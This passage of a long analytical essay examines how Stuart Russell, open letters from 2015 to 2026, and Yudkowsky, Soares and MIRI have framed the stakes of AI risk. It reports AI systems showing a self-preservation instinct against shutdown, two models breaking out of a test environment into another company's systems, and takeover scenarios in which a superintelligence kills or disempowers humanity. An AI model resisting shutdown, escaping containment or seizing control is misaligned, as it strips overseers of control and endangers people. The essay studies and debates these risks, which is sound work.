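Russell still warns of human extinction, but much of his advice has changed. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that in February he still talked about King Midas and complained that governments were letting companies build something that might "kill every single person on Earth". In 2019 he had written that progress towards superhuman intelligence seemed unstoppable, and had put his hopes in rebuilding the foundations of AI. In Delhi he told the audience that training language models on vast amounts of text was "intrinsically unsafe".

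By September Russell wanted governments to make companies show that a system was safe before releasing it, as they do with aeroplanes and medicines. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed slowing down. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell compares merely slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He also uses chimpanzees in place of gorillas, to argue that we may be as unable to imagine how a superintelligence would kill us as chimpanzees are to imagine nuclear weapons.

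His account of why a machine would resist its off switch has also shifted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explained that self-preservation was "not caused by a built-in instinct" but followed from having almost any goal. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Russell says observation shows that AI systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct". He may mean that they have learned it from human writing. If so, his argument now depends on what particular systems do, and experiments could count against it. In the same interview he imagines machines that block the sun until the Earth freezes and everyone dies within about 72 hours, though the air would take far longer than that to freeze. He also describes a slower loss, which he still calls enfeeblement, in which people do less and less of the thinking. He doesn't mention other planets or the number of people who might one day live on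 them.

Russell also talks about smaller disasters. Gilman, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the head of one AI company had told Russell that governments would not act until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Russell said such a disaster could be a cyberattack on a national power grid or an engineered disease. He estimated that Chernobyl killed about four thousand people and cost about a trillion dollars.

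The safety standard Russell proposed in Delhi comes from nuclear power. He said that European plants must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million a year, and that AI companies were "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". His arithmetic is loose, since even the 70% risk he attributed to some engineers is only seven million times larger and isn't an annual figure. But a tenth of that risk would still be far too high by his standard.

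Applying the nuclear standard to human extinction would allow 800 expected deaths a year among the 8 billion people now alive, and a chance of about 1 in 100,000 that humanity died out within a century. Most living people would probably accept that. But Russell often asks how we can keep power over machines "forever", and the same yearly risk adds up to nearly 10% over a million years. Someone who took "forever" literally, and cared about everyone who might live in those years, would have to demand a stricter standard than the one Russell borrowed.

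## What open letters and expert statements say is at stake, 2015 to 2026

Russell has signed many of the best-known open letters about AI. He can give his own reasons in a book, but an open letter has to be acceptable to hundreds of people who may agree on little else. Organisers therefore have a motive to leave out any claim that would deter signatories, unless the letter's recommendation depends on it.

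Suppose that 80 out of 100 experts accept that AI might escape human control, and that 24 of those 80 also think it would be a tragedy if trillions of future people were never born. A letter that makes only the first claim could get 80 signatures, while one that makes both could get 24. If the first claim is enough to support the letter's recommendation, adding the second loses 56 signatures for no benefit.

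The organisers of a 2017 conference at Asilomar, in California, looked for principles that "we could all agree on", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017). They kept a principle only if 90% of the scientists there accepted it, as New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* reported. Under that rule, a list could pass even if nobody accepted all of it. For example, if a different tenth of the scientists rejected each of ten principles, nobody would accept all ten. If each of the 23 principles on the final list had exactly 90% support, and opinions about them were independent, about 9% of the scientists would have accepted every one (0.9 to the power of 23). Real opinions cluster, so the true share was probably higher.

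### The statements

The Future of Life Institute organised several of the main statements. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for research on making AI systems do what we want. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference in California. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*.

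In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* with more than twenty others, and *Science* published a revised version in 2024. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have produced joint statements since October 2023. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind demanded a "right to warn" the public about their employers' technology. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi, called it the most important open letter in years.

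| Date | Organiser or authors | Words naming the stakes | What they invoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | "potential pitfalls" | Present lives, if anything |
| January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" | Humankind |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | "loss of control of our civilization" | Present lives and humankind |
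| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | "the risk of extinction from AI" | Present lives and humankind |
| October 2023, revised May 2024 | Bengio, Hinton and others | "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" | Present lives and humankind |
| March 2024 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing | "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" | Present lives and humankind |
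| June 2024 | AI company employees | "loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction" | Present lives and humankind |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and "even potential human extinction" | Present lives and humankind |
| July 2026 | AI company employees | "a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed" | Left open |

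None of these phrases mentions other planets or counts the people who might live on them. The stakes in the third column became more alarming between 2015 and 2023, when extinction was added, but they did not extend beyond humankind.

Statements that made stronger claims lost some prominent signatories. In 2015 Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the same letter as Yudkowsky. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which used the word "extinction", but LeCun did not. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, noted that the pause letter had few signatures from the leading laboratories. People who build AI were more willing to sign a warning that it might cause human extinction than a call to pause for six months.

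### Grand words about life on Earth

The Asilomar phrase about "the history of life on Earth" is the closest any of these statements comes to a cosmic claim. That history covers about four billion years, and the organisers could have chosen a shorter one, such as the history of technology. But the phrase refers only to the past and to one planet. It also leaves open whether the change would be good, so people who expect AI to cure every disease and people who expect it to kill us all could both sign the statement. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and the arrival of oxygen in the atmosphere were both profound changes in the history of life on Earth.

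The AI researcher Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, agreed that AI would change human life in ways nobody could predict. He argued that the public therefore needed to know the purposes of advanced AI systems. His argument is more about companies keeping secrets from their customers than about humanity's cosmic future.

A neighbouring principle contains a more interesting ambiguity. It calls for efforts against catastrophic or existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact". The principle leaves out how to measure the size of that impact. For a 1% risk of extinction, someone who counts only people now alive gets the familiar 80 million expected deaths, while someone who uses Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth gets

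0.01 × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁴

lives, more than a million times as many. The two could both accept the principle and disagree enormously about the budget. The preamble does mention the benefits of AI "in the decades and centuries ahead", which reaches past the people now alive, but a few centuries are nothing beside the billion years in Bostrom's calculation.

The pause letter repeated the phrase about life on Earth and added questions about propaganda, jobs and the loss of civilisation. One was whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", to which Moravec would have answered yes. The question works as a warning only for readers who think being replaced is bad, though they may think so for any number of reasons, including the wish to stay alive. To support the claim that AI poses profound risks, a footnote cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*,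 Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Russell's *Human Compatible* alongside *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others about the harms of language models. The letter did not include any of Bostrom's arithmetic.

Modest stakes were enough to justify the pause. Even people who hoped superintelligence would give them enormously long lives would gain from waiting six months if the wait lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points (half the 0.75 points that would justify a full year). The signatories didn't estimate how much the pause would lower that risk, which was a bigger weakness in the case than anything about the value of the future. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little.

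### The 2023 sentence

The 2023 statement is 22 words long. It calls for the world to treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority "alongside" other dangers to whole societies, and gives nuclear war and pandemics as examples.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or the steps to prevent them. He thought that a long list of "30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public deserved to know the stakes.

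The organisers also wanted to help researchers who were afraid to speak. David Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement. He said that for most of his career human extinction from AI had been a taboo subject, and researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. The Center's preamble describes the aim as creating "common knowledge", meaning that everybody knows that everybody else knows. If 200 worried researchers will each speak up only when at least 50 colleagues do the same, and each thinks she is nearly alone, all 200 stay silent. Publishing their names together can end the silence without changing anyone's opinion of AI. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out". More than 350 people had signed by the day of its release.

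Naming pandemics and nuclear war was clever, because hardly anyone considers it eccentric to worry about them. But the comparison assumes that governments already treat both as priorities, which is doubtful for pandemics. It also assumes that AI is roughly as dangerous, which depends on what one counts.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, and a 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion. (Both probabilities are only for illustration.) The expected deaths are

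0.02 × 5,000,000,000 = 100,000,000

for the war and 80 million for AI. "Alongside" is then the right word. Now count future people as well, and suppose that the survivors of the war eventually rebuild civilisation. The war still costs about 10⁸ lives in expectation, but extinction costs 10¹⁴. For someone with the total view, putting the two side by side understates the danger from AI a million times over.

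The comparison therefore suits a reader who counts present lives better than one who counts future lives across the cosmos. A longtermist could still sign by reading "alongside" as the minimum priority that extinction risk deserves. Krueger (2026) has since asked for more in *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority*, arguing that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This argument doesn't depend on humanity's future in space either.

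AI also differs from pandemics and nuclear war in having large benefits. If we could abolish pandemics, the only question would be how much to spend, whereas abolishing advanced AI would mean giving up whatever medicines and wealth it might bring. A person can agree that all three dangers deserve the same effort and still not know what to give up to reduce the danger from AI. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks called for the "same level of effort" that countries had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war, but he did not mention that nuclear weapons earn their owners no profit.

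The statement doesn't say how likely extinction is, or when or how it might happen. It also doesn't rule out machines replacing us and flourishing, although anyone who thought that outcome good would have had little reason to sign. The press release names Andrew Barto as "an author" of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. His co-author, Sutton, expects AI to succeed humans and thinks we should be proud of it.

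In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, an AI professor complained that warnings like these outline no specific pathway to extinction, and so leave readers with "a generic sense of alarm". The complaint is fair if the warnings are meant as advice, because the right response depends on the pathway. Regulating the laboratories that make DNA to order might help against engineered diseases, but it would do little about a machine that escapes human control. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reported that Hendrycks's own list of pathways included bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. But naming any pathway in the statement would have given somebody a reason not to sign it.

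A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation as dangers alongside extinction. The Center also supported proposals from researchers who study present harms, such as making developers legally liable for what their systems do, and hoped for "a broad coalition". People can support liability for quite different reasons, because it would apply to both copyright infringement and chemical weapons.

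### "Or" instead of "and"

Listing several stakes gave later organisers another way to satisfy people who disagree. The employees who wanted a right to warn described risks that "range from" the entrenchment of existing inequalities, through manipulation and misinformation, to human extinction. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* covers a similar range, from people becoming economically obsolete, through lost freedom and threats to national security, to extinction.

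Adding a claim to a letter with "or" increases the number of people who can sign, because they need to accept only one of the claims, while adding it with "and" reduces the number. If 40% of the people an organiser approaches fear extinction and another 30% fear only for jobs and freedom, a letter that offers either reason can attract 70%. The 2025 statement had over 134,000 signatures by the following spring, and the signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

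The drawback is that every item on the list has to support the recommendation, or some people will have signed for a reason that doesn't. The employees' requests clearly met this condition. They asked companies to allow criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns and not retaliate against people who speak out, all of which would help expose a biased product as well as a lethal one. A prohibition on superintelligence follows less clearly from every item, because someone afraid of mass unemployment might prefer to tax the machines' owners and share out the money.

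The statement partly deals with this by allowing the ban to be lifted only with strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably. If extinction were the only worry, scientific consensus might be enough. Requiring public support makes sense for people who expect to survive superintelligence but don't want strangers to decide what their lives will be like afterwards. The same concern appears throughout the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2026. It contrasts replacing people "in ever more roles" with using AI to amplify human potential and protect dignity and liberty.

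*Managing AI Risks* also warns of extinction along with a milder outcome, "marginalization", in which humans might be pushed aside like Russell's gorillas but go on living. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A company that took either outcome seriously could justify such a large share without asking what humanity might do in a billion years.

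In the Beijing statement, "existential" could have Bostrom's technical meaning, which includes the loss of a great future. But the scientists added "within our lifetimes". A disaster that soon would affect the signatories themselves, so even a reader who gives no weight to the unborn has a reason to prevent it. The Elders, a group of former national leaders, came closer to asking for longer-term thinking in February 2024, when they joined the Institute in calling for "long-view leadership on existential threats". The threats they named were the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI, all of which can harm people now alive.

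By 2026 the public argument had shifted towards the speed of AI development. "Pacing the Frontier" opens with the hope of a dramatically better future, then turns to AI companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. It appeared soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Zvi all endorsed it. Zvi explained that it increased his hope "that we will manage to not die", a stake the opening lines do not state explicitly.

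In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio co-wrote a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others about an intelligence explosion, the runaway process that Good named in 1965. How fast machines might improve themselves is part of the premise that AI is dangerous, and it can matter as much to a father who wants his children to grow up as to someone who wants to settle the Virgo Supercluster.

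### Why people signed

A signature is weak evidence of the signer's reasons. Shortly after the pause letter appeared, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked signatories what they had meant by signing it. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports on interviews and questionnaires with 37 of them. The students had approached the first hundred, according to MIT News, which quoted a *Wired* article on the results. Relatively few respondents were worried about a looming threat to humanity. Most agreed with the spirit of the letter, but many neither expected a pause nor advocated one.

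Many people who signed the letter did not themselves call for the pause it demanded. This suggests they signed to express general concern or to start a debate.

The study is small, though, and Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a university course, without peer review. Even a random sample of 37 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and the first hundred signatories were not a random sample of the more than 31,000 who eventually signed. Those who answered may also have differed from those who didn't. The researchers set out to learn about concerns beyond existential threats, so they were likely to hear a good deal about such concerns. But the interviewees read and approved the descriptions of their views, so the study is unlikely to misrepresent them badly.

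The Future of Life Institute warned in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

No comparable study of the 2023 extinction statement seems to exist, but one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, explained how he had read it in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. Writing two days after the statement's release, he said he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as a comparison that put AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

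Schneier's mistake is easy to understand, because the second half of the sentence mentions disasters that most people imagine surviving, and he took the first half to describe a risk of similar scale. We don't know how many others read it the same way, but if they did, the wording that attracted so many names also made each name less informative about what the signer believed. Schneier agreed with three critics who thought most signatories believed runaway AI was still a long way off, but that was the critics' opinion, and they had not surveyed anyone.

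The motives behind the 2026 letter are similarly uncertain. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". He said they were concerned about how the technology was advancing, and that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. His account is secondhand, but it is what one would expect of people who still work at those companies.

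### What silence about the far future shows

The public case for AI safety can be stated without cosmic claims. Organisers had every reason to make that case persuasive, and they left those claims out. The reasons they did give are also sufficient for the milder recommendations, such as more safety research.

Silence alone would not prove this, because an argument that omits a necessary premise may just be a bad argument. We also have to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises that remain. That check gets harder as the demands grow, because a long prohibition burdens living people in ways that a research programme doesn't.

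Some signatories of the 2015 letter had cosmic hopes. Bostrom, Ord, Armstrong and Sandberg all signed it, and it appeared months after Bostrom estimated that the future could hold 10⁵⁸ lives. Tegmark, the letter's contact person, published a book two years later with a chapter on our cosmic endowment. The letter came out of a conference in Puerto Rico organised by an institute that works "to mitigate existential risks to humanity", as Stop Killer Robots pointed out at the time. The letter itself mentions no such risks, but the research agenda attached to it discusses losing control of superintelligent machines.

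We also can't infer that everyone who signed shared Bostrom's hopes, since LeCun signed too. Suppose that 30% of AI researchers care greatly about the cosmic future, and that nine in ten of them would sign a letter calling for safer AI. If nine in ten of the other researchers would also sign, the share of signatories who care greatly about the cosmic future will still be 30%. A signature is evidence about someone's private beliefs only if people with those beliefs sign at a different rate from everyone else, and organisers word the letters to keep that difference small.

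We can learn what a signatory believes only from what he or she has written alone. Ord, for example, has explained that the long-term future moves him most, but that the deaths of people now alive would be reason enough to act. The difference between those two reasons hardly matters while the danger is large. If safety research made the danger tiny, a signatory who considered only people now alive might move on to other work, while one who also considered future generations would want to carry on.

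## The turn to "everyone dies" in AI risk advocacy since 2022

Organisers of open letters left out the far future so that more people would sign. In 2022 two writers advised effective altruists to leave it out when explaining AI risk to newcomers. Over the next three years, the best-known campaigners made it their main message that AI would kill the people listening and their children. Barrat and Tallinn had said much the same in 2013, but now people with strong hopes for a cosmic future were putting this warning first too.

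### "You and everyone you know"

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, had recently joined Anthropic when he wrote *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022). He argued that two claims are enough to justify most of what effective altruists recommend. One is that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and the other is that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. His own estimate for AI was 10% to 20%, with high uncertainty.

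Nanda was highly sceptical of the total view and had some sympathy for person-affecting views. He still worked full time on AI safety, and thought his disagreements with longtermists had almost no effect on what he should do. He wanted introductory courses to spend less time on ideas like astronomical waste, because each controversial premise could put off more newcomers. He also thought people could accept his conclusion without a formal theory of expected value, since everyone wants the failure rate of bridges and aeroplanes to be far below 0.1%.

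Nanda's thresholds concern the size of the danger, but a person choosing a career also needs to know how much of it she could remove. Suppose that 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together remove a tenth of a 1% risk. They save

0.1 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

lives in expectation, or 800 each. Someone who instead gave $10,000 a year for forty years to the best health charities, at about $4,300 a life, would save 93. If the risk were only 0.01%, the safety career would save 8 lives and the donor would do better. (The tenth is a guess, and nobody has good evidence for a better one.) Nanda conceded that longtermist claims might matter much more to anyone who rejected his probabilities.

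Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made the message more personal in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. If you are under about fifty, he wrote, unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He cited a report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Those figures are for when the technology arrives, so they must be multiplied by the chance that it goes wrong. Using Ord's 20% for that chance, the risk of catastrophe by 2052 is 10%, about the same as the chance that an American aged thirty dies of any cause before sixty. The chance of dying from AI would be somewhat lower, because Ord's figure includes catastrophes that people survive.

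Alexander then looked for a choice on which longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would disagree. Suppose you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of killing all 10 billion people, and suppose poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Counting only people now alive, the options are equal:

1,000,000,000 × 0.1 = 10,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000,000.

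A longtermist would prevent the war so that future generations could be born. Alexander admitted that he had rigged the example, since nobody can be certain of lifting a billion people out of poverty. In practice, he estimated, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which good charities could save for $30 million. He thought a funder with that much money could probably reduce the risk by much more than a millionth.

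He did find some real disagreements, though he thought they rarely mattered. A project that raised economic growth by 0.01% a year would make people only 0.3% richer after thirty years but about 10% richer after a thousand, so a longtermist has more reason to fund it. The journalist Matthew Yglesias took Alexander's side outside the movement, in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*

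MacAskill, who was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, disagreed. In his reply to Alexander, he worried about recruiting people to a means rather than to the goal the movement cared about. He gave the example of people told to eat less meat for their health, who may switch from beef to chicken. That is bad for animals, because a cow provides far more meals than a chicken. Similarly, people who joined only to avoid dying might ignore the danger that someone uses aligned AI to lock in bad values. They might leave if AI progress slowed. They might even decide that the chance of an enormously long and happy life was worth a small risk, and try to build AI faster.

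His last worry is serious for anyone who wants a long pause, but less so for someone who only wants more safety research, because even people who want the benefits soon have to survive to enjoy them.

### Asking only for survivors

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons he expected artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people in all areas) to kill everyone. He had once hoped to give a superintelligence goals that would fill the future with value, but now he set a much lower standard. In the version on MIRI's website, he says he would settle for a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and adds that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

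Yudkowsky lowered the standard because he thought researchers were failing to meet even the lower one. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but if a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody gets a second try. Testing weaker systems helps only if what we learn from them still applies to stronger ones, and some problems, such as Bostrom's treacherous turn, may appear only in the stronger ones. One careful company can't solve the problem by building only weak machines, because a less careful one will build a strong machine soon afterwards. He thought humanity could probably solve these problems with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

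He mentions the cosmos briefly when he imagines going back in time after each machine "destroyed all the galaxies", but the argument would be the same if he had written "Earth".

The following March, Yudkowsky took this message to *TIME* magazine in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which went far beyond the pause letter he had refused to sign. He wanted governments to stop large training runs everywhere, by force if necessary. He wrote of the day when he and his partner might hold each other because a child called Nina finally had a chance to live. He argued that a policy this drastic could succeed only if policymakers realised that "their own kids are going to die too".

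He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent such training runs. People usually associate this kind of trade with cosmic stakes. To see whether it depends on them, suppose that enforcing a ban would remove the danger from AI but might cause a war that kills 5 billion people, after which the survivors rebuild. The table shows how large a risk of war would be acceptable, first counting only expected deaths and then including Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth.

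| Chance that AI kills everyone without a ban | Acceptable risk of war, counting people now alive | Acceptable risk of war, counting future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Any | Any |
| 10% | 16% | Any |
| 1% | 1.6% | Any |
| 0.01% | 0.016% | Any |

At 99%, Yudkowsky doesn't need future generations, because even a certain nuclear war would kill fewer living people than AI would. At 1%, someone who counts only people now alive should refuse all but a small risk of war, while a longtermist who follows the sum literally would accept any risk at all. A very high probability has taken over the job that a very large future used to do. That makes the moral premise easier to accept and the factual one much harder. (Many people would also object to starting a war that kills billions even if the sums favoured it.)

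Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI soon reorganised the institute around the same demand. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that they had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier development "for a very long time". They now prioritised communicating with policymakers and the public.

MIRI's communications strategy, published in May 2024, aims to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It says that strong enough laws will pass only if policymakers understand that misaligned superhuman systems "will kill everyone, including their children". Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. Its communications manager answered that plenty of other organisations already were, that audiences notice manipulation, and that a watered-down message could not win such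 a large concession.

According to the strategy's first footnote, never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic and "would squander a great deal of potential". This is Bostrom's old premise, but here it is a reason to resume development once people know how to do it safely, after stopping because of the prospect of everyone dying. Someone who rejects the premise can still support a shutdown and might prefer to make it permanent.

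The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. The group holds street protests, starting with a small one in Brussels, and wants an international treaty to stop companies training more powerful general systems until they can do so safely. Its campaigners talk about job losses and disinformation as well as extinction, so people who don't expect AI to kill everyone can still join its protests. MIRI left protests to groups like PauseAI because it didn't think it would be good at them.

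### If Anyone Builds It

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put the message into the title of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Companies grow modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and nobody understands the result well enough to know what it will pursue.
2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as though it wants things, because persistence is useful.
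3. What it ends up wanting will differ from what its trainers intended. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners.
4. Hardly any such set of strange wants would be best satisfied by a world full of free and happy people.
5. A superintelligence that wanted something else would defeat humanity.
6. Its makers would have to get its goals right on the first attempt that mattered, and they are nowhere near able to.
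7. Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

Soares keeps the condition about methods when he speaks in public. Asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he said yes, if we build it soon with anything like today's methods and understanding. He and Yudkowsky don't claim that nobody could ever build it safely.

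None of the steps mentions future generations. The book's conclusion is also much stronger than Bostrom's in 2014, when he called catastrophe a plausible default outcome. If a reader gives each of the first six steps a 99% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the conclusion has a 94% chance. That falls to 53% if each step has a 90% chance, and to 12% if each has a 70% chance. Even a 12% chance amounts to nearly a billion expected deaths and would justify drastic precautions, but people wouldn't describe it as "everyone dies".

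Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone matters most in their policy recommendations. They want an international ban on advancing towards superintelligence, and suggest that even nine of the best chips of 2024 may be too many for anyone to own without monitoring. Such restrictions would deprive living people of some benefits. A writer who put the risk at 1% would have to weigh those benefits against the danger, and might appeal to the interests of future generations to decide between them. Yudkowsky and Soares see no such trade-off, because they expect that people would not live to enjoy benefits such as new medicines.

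The book became a bestseller, but even some readers who feared AI thought it claimed too much. Clara Collier, reviewing it in *Asterisk* magazine, objected that it relied on a sudden jump to superintelligence without adequately defending that assumption. If abilities grow gradually, people may get several chances to learn from mistakes that don't kill them. MacAskill thought the book relied too heavily on an analogy with evolution, which can't inspect what it produces or change its method halfway through, as engineers can. Both objections are reasons to think extinction is less likely, but they don't dispute what is at stake. In 2026 Bostrom accepted the risk but challenged the comparison with not building superintelligence, arguing that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

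### If the machines spared us

The phrase "everyone dies" is also partly a prediction about what machines would do after taking over. Soares defended it in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argued that a machine completely indifferent to people could burn plants and animals for energy, or surround the sun with solar collectors and leave Earth to freeze. It would also have reason to stop us from building a rival superintelligence. He mentioned that extra energy might let it reach more galaxies before the expansion of space carried them out of range, so he still used the cosmos to predict how the machine would behave.

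Paul Christiano, who used to run the alignment team at OpenAI, thought billions of deaths were about 50% likely after an AI takeover, rather than 99%. He estimated that killing us would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, and that keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, so he thought it would need only a very slight preference for our survival to spare us. He compared this to humanity's own spending. A trillionth of our resources is about $100 a year, and we spend more than that on helping endangered species and respecting gods most of us don't believe in. He expected deaths to come mainly from wars between AI systems, from weaker systems that needed to kill people to win, or from systems with preferences that conflicted with our survival.

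In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky answered a similar argument by comparing sunlight to money. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault will not send you $77.18 just because he can afford it. That is true, but rich people do give money to the few things they care about, as when Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame. For Christiano to be right, humanity must be more like the cathedral than like a stranger asking for money. That seems at least possible, since people made the machine and filled its training data with their concerns. In the essay Christiano was criticising, Soares had already argued that making a machine care about us even slightly, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost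 as hard as the whole alignment problem. In his reply, though, he called it "moderately likely" that a machine would care a tiny bit about something like humans. He added that if it replaced us with an optimised imitation, he would still count that as killing us.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* breaks the question into parts. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at this AI safety organisation, guesses that the machines would have some slight motive to keep people alive in 85% of takeovers, and that this motive would fail to protect us in about a fifth of those cases. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from machines that actively want to harm people, he gets a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore

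0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5.

If the chance of takeover is 10%, this comes to about 400 million expected deaths, compared with 800 million if every takeover kills everyone. Greenblatt calls his numbers very speculative and doubts that such a difference should change what anyone does. He is surely right about research budgets, but the difference could matter for a proposal like Yudkowsky's to accept some other risk to human life in order to stop AI.

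Soares told Christiano that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid turned into a computer. He hadn't thought about it much, because it mattered little compared with "securing the cosmic endowment in the name of Fun". He would therefore say that we had lost nearly everything even if the machines spared us.

Christiano would also call it a terrible loss, though he gives more weight to the lives saved. He said a chance of billions of deaths would be unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%, and that he also cared about humanity building an excellent civilisation. He thought handing over control would probably be a serious and irreversible mistake even if nobody died, though that outcome might relieve a reader who had worried only about her children's lives.

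Another participant thought this risked deceiving people. Most people care much more about whether they and their families die than about who controls the galaxies. If a campaigner who cares mostly about the galaxies exaggerates the risk of death, he may frighten people into serving a goal they don't share. The participant compared this to a climate activist falsely saying that everyone will die soon after the world misses an emissions target. Soares rejected the charge, and he clearly believed that an indifferent machine would kill us. He also said he would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be stuck in the Solar System. But his lack of interest in the exact probability of death is awkward, because he later used the claim that everyone dies in a book title.

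In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares wrote that he would count it as a win if the endowment went to strange artificial minds having their own sort of fun, even if he could hardly understand it. Moravec or Faggella might agree with that, but Soares expected the machines we are on course to build to leave the universe bleak and desolate. People can wish an alien ant-queen well, he wrote, but that doesn't make her wish them well in return. He argued that our concern for other kinds of minds is a human value, so machines won't acquire it merely by becoming clever. In a footnote, he put the region at stake at about a billion light-years around Earth.

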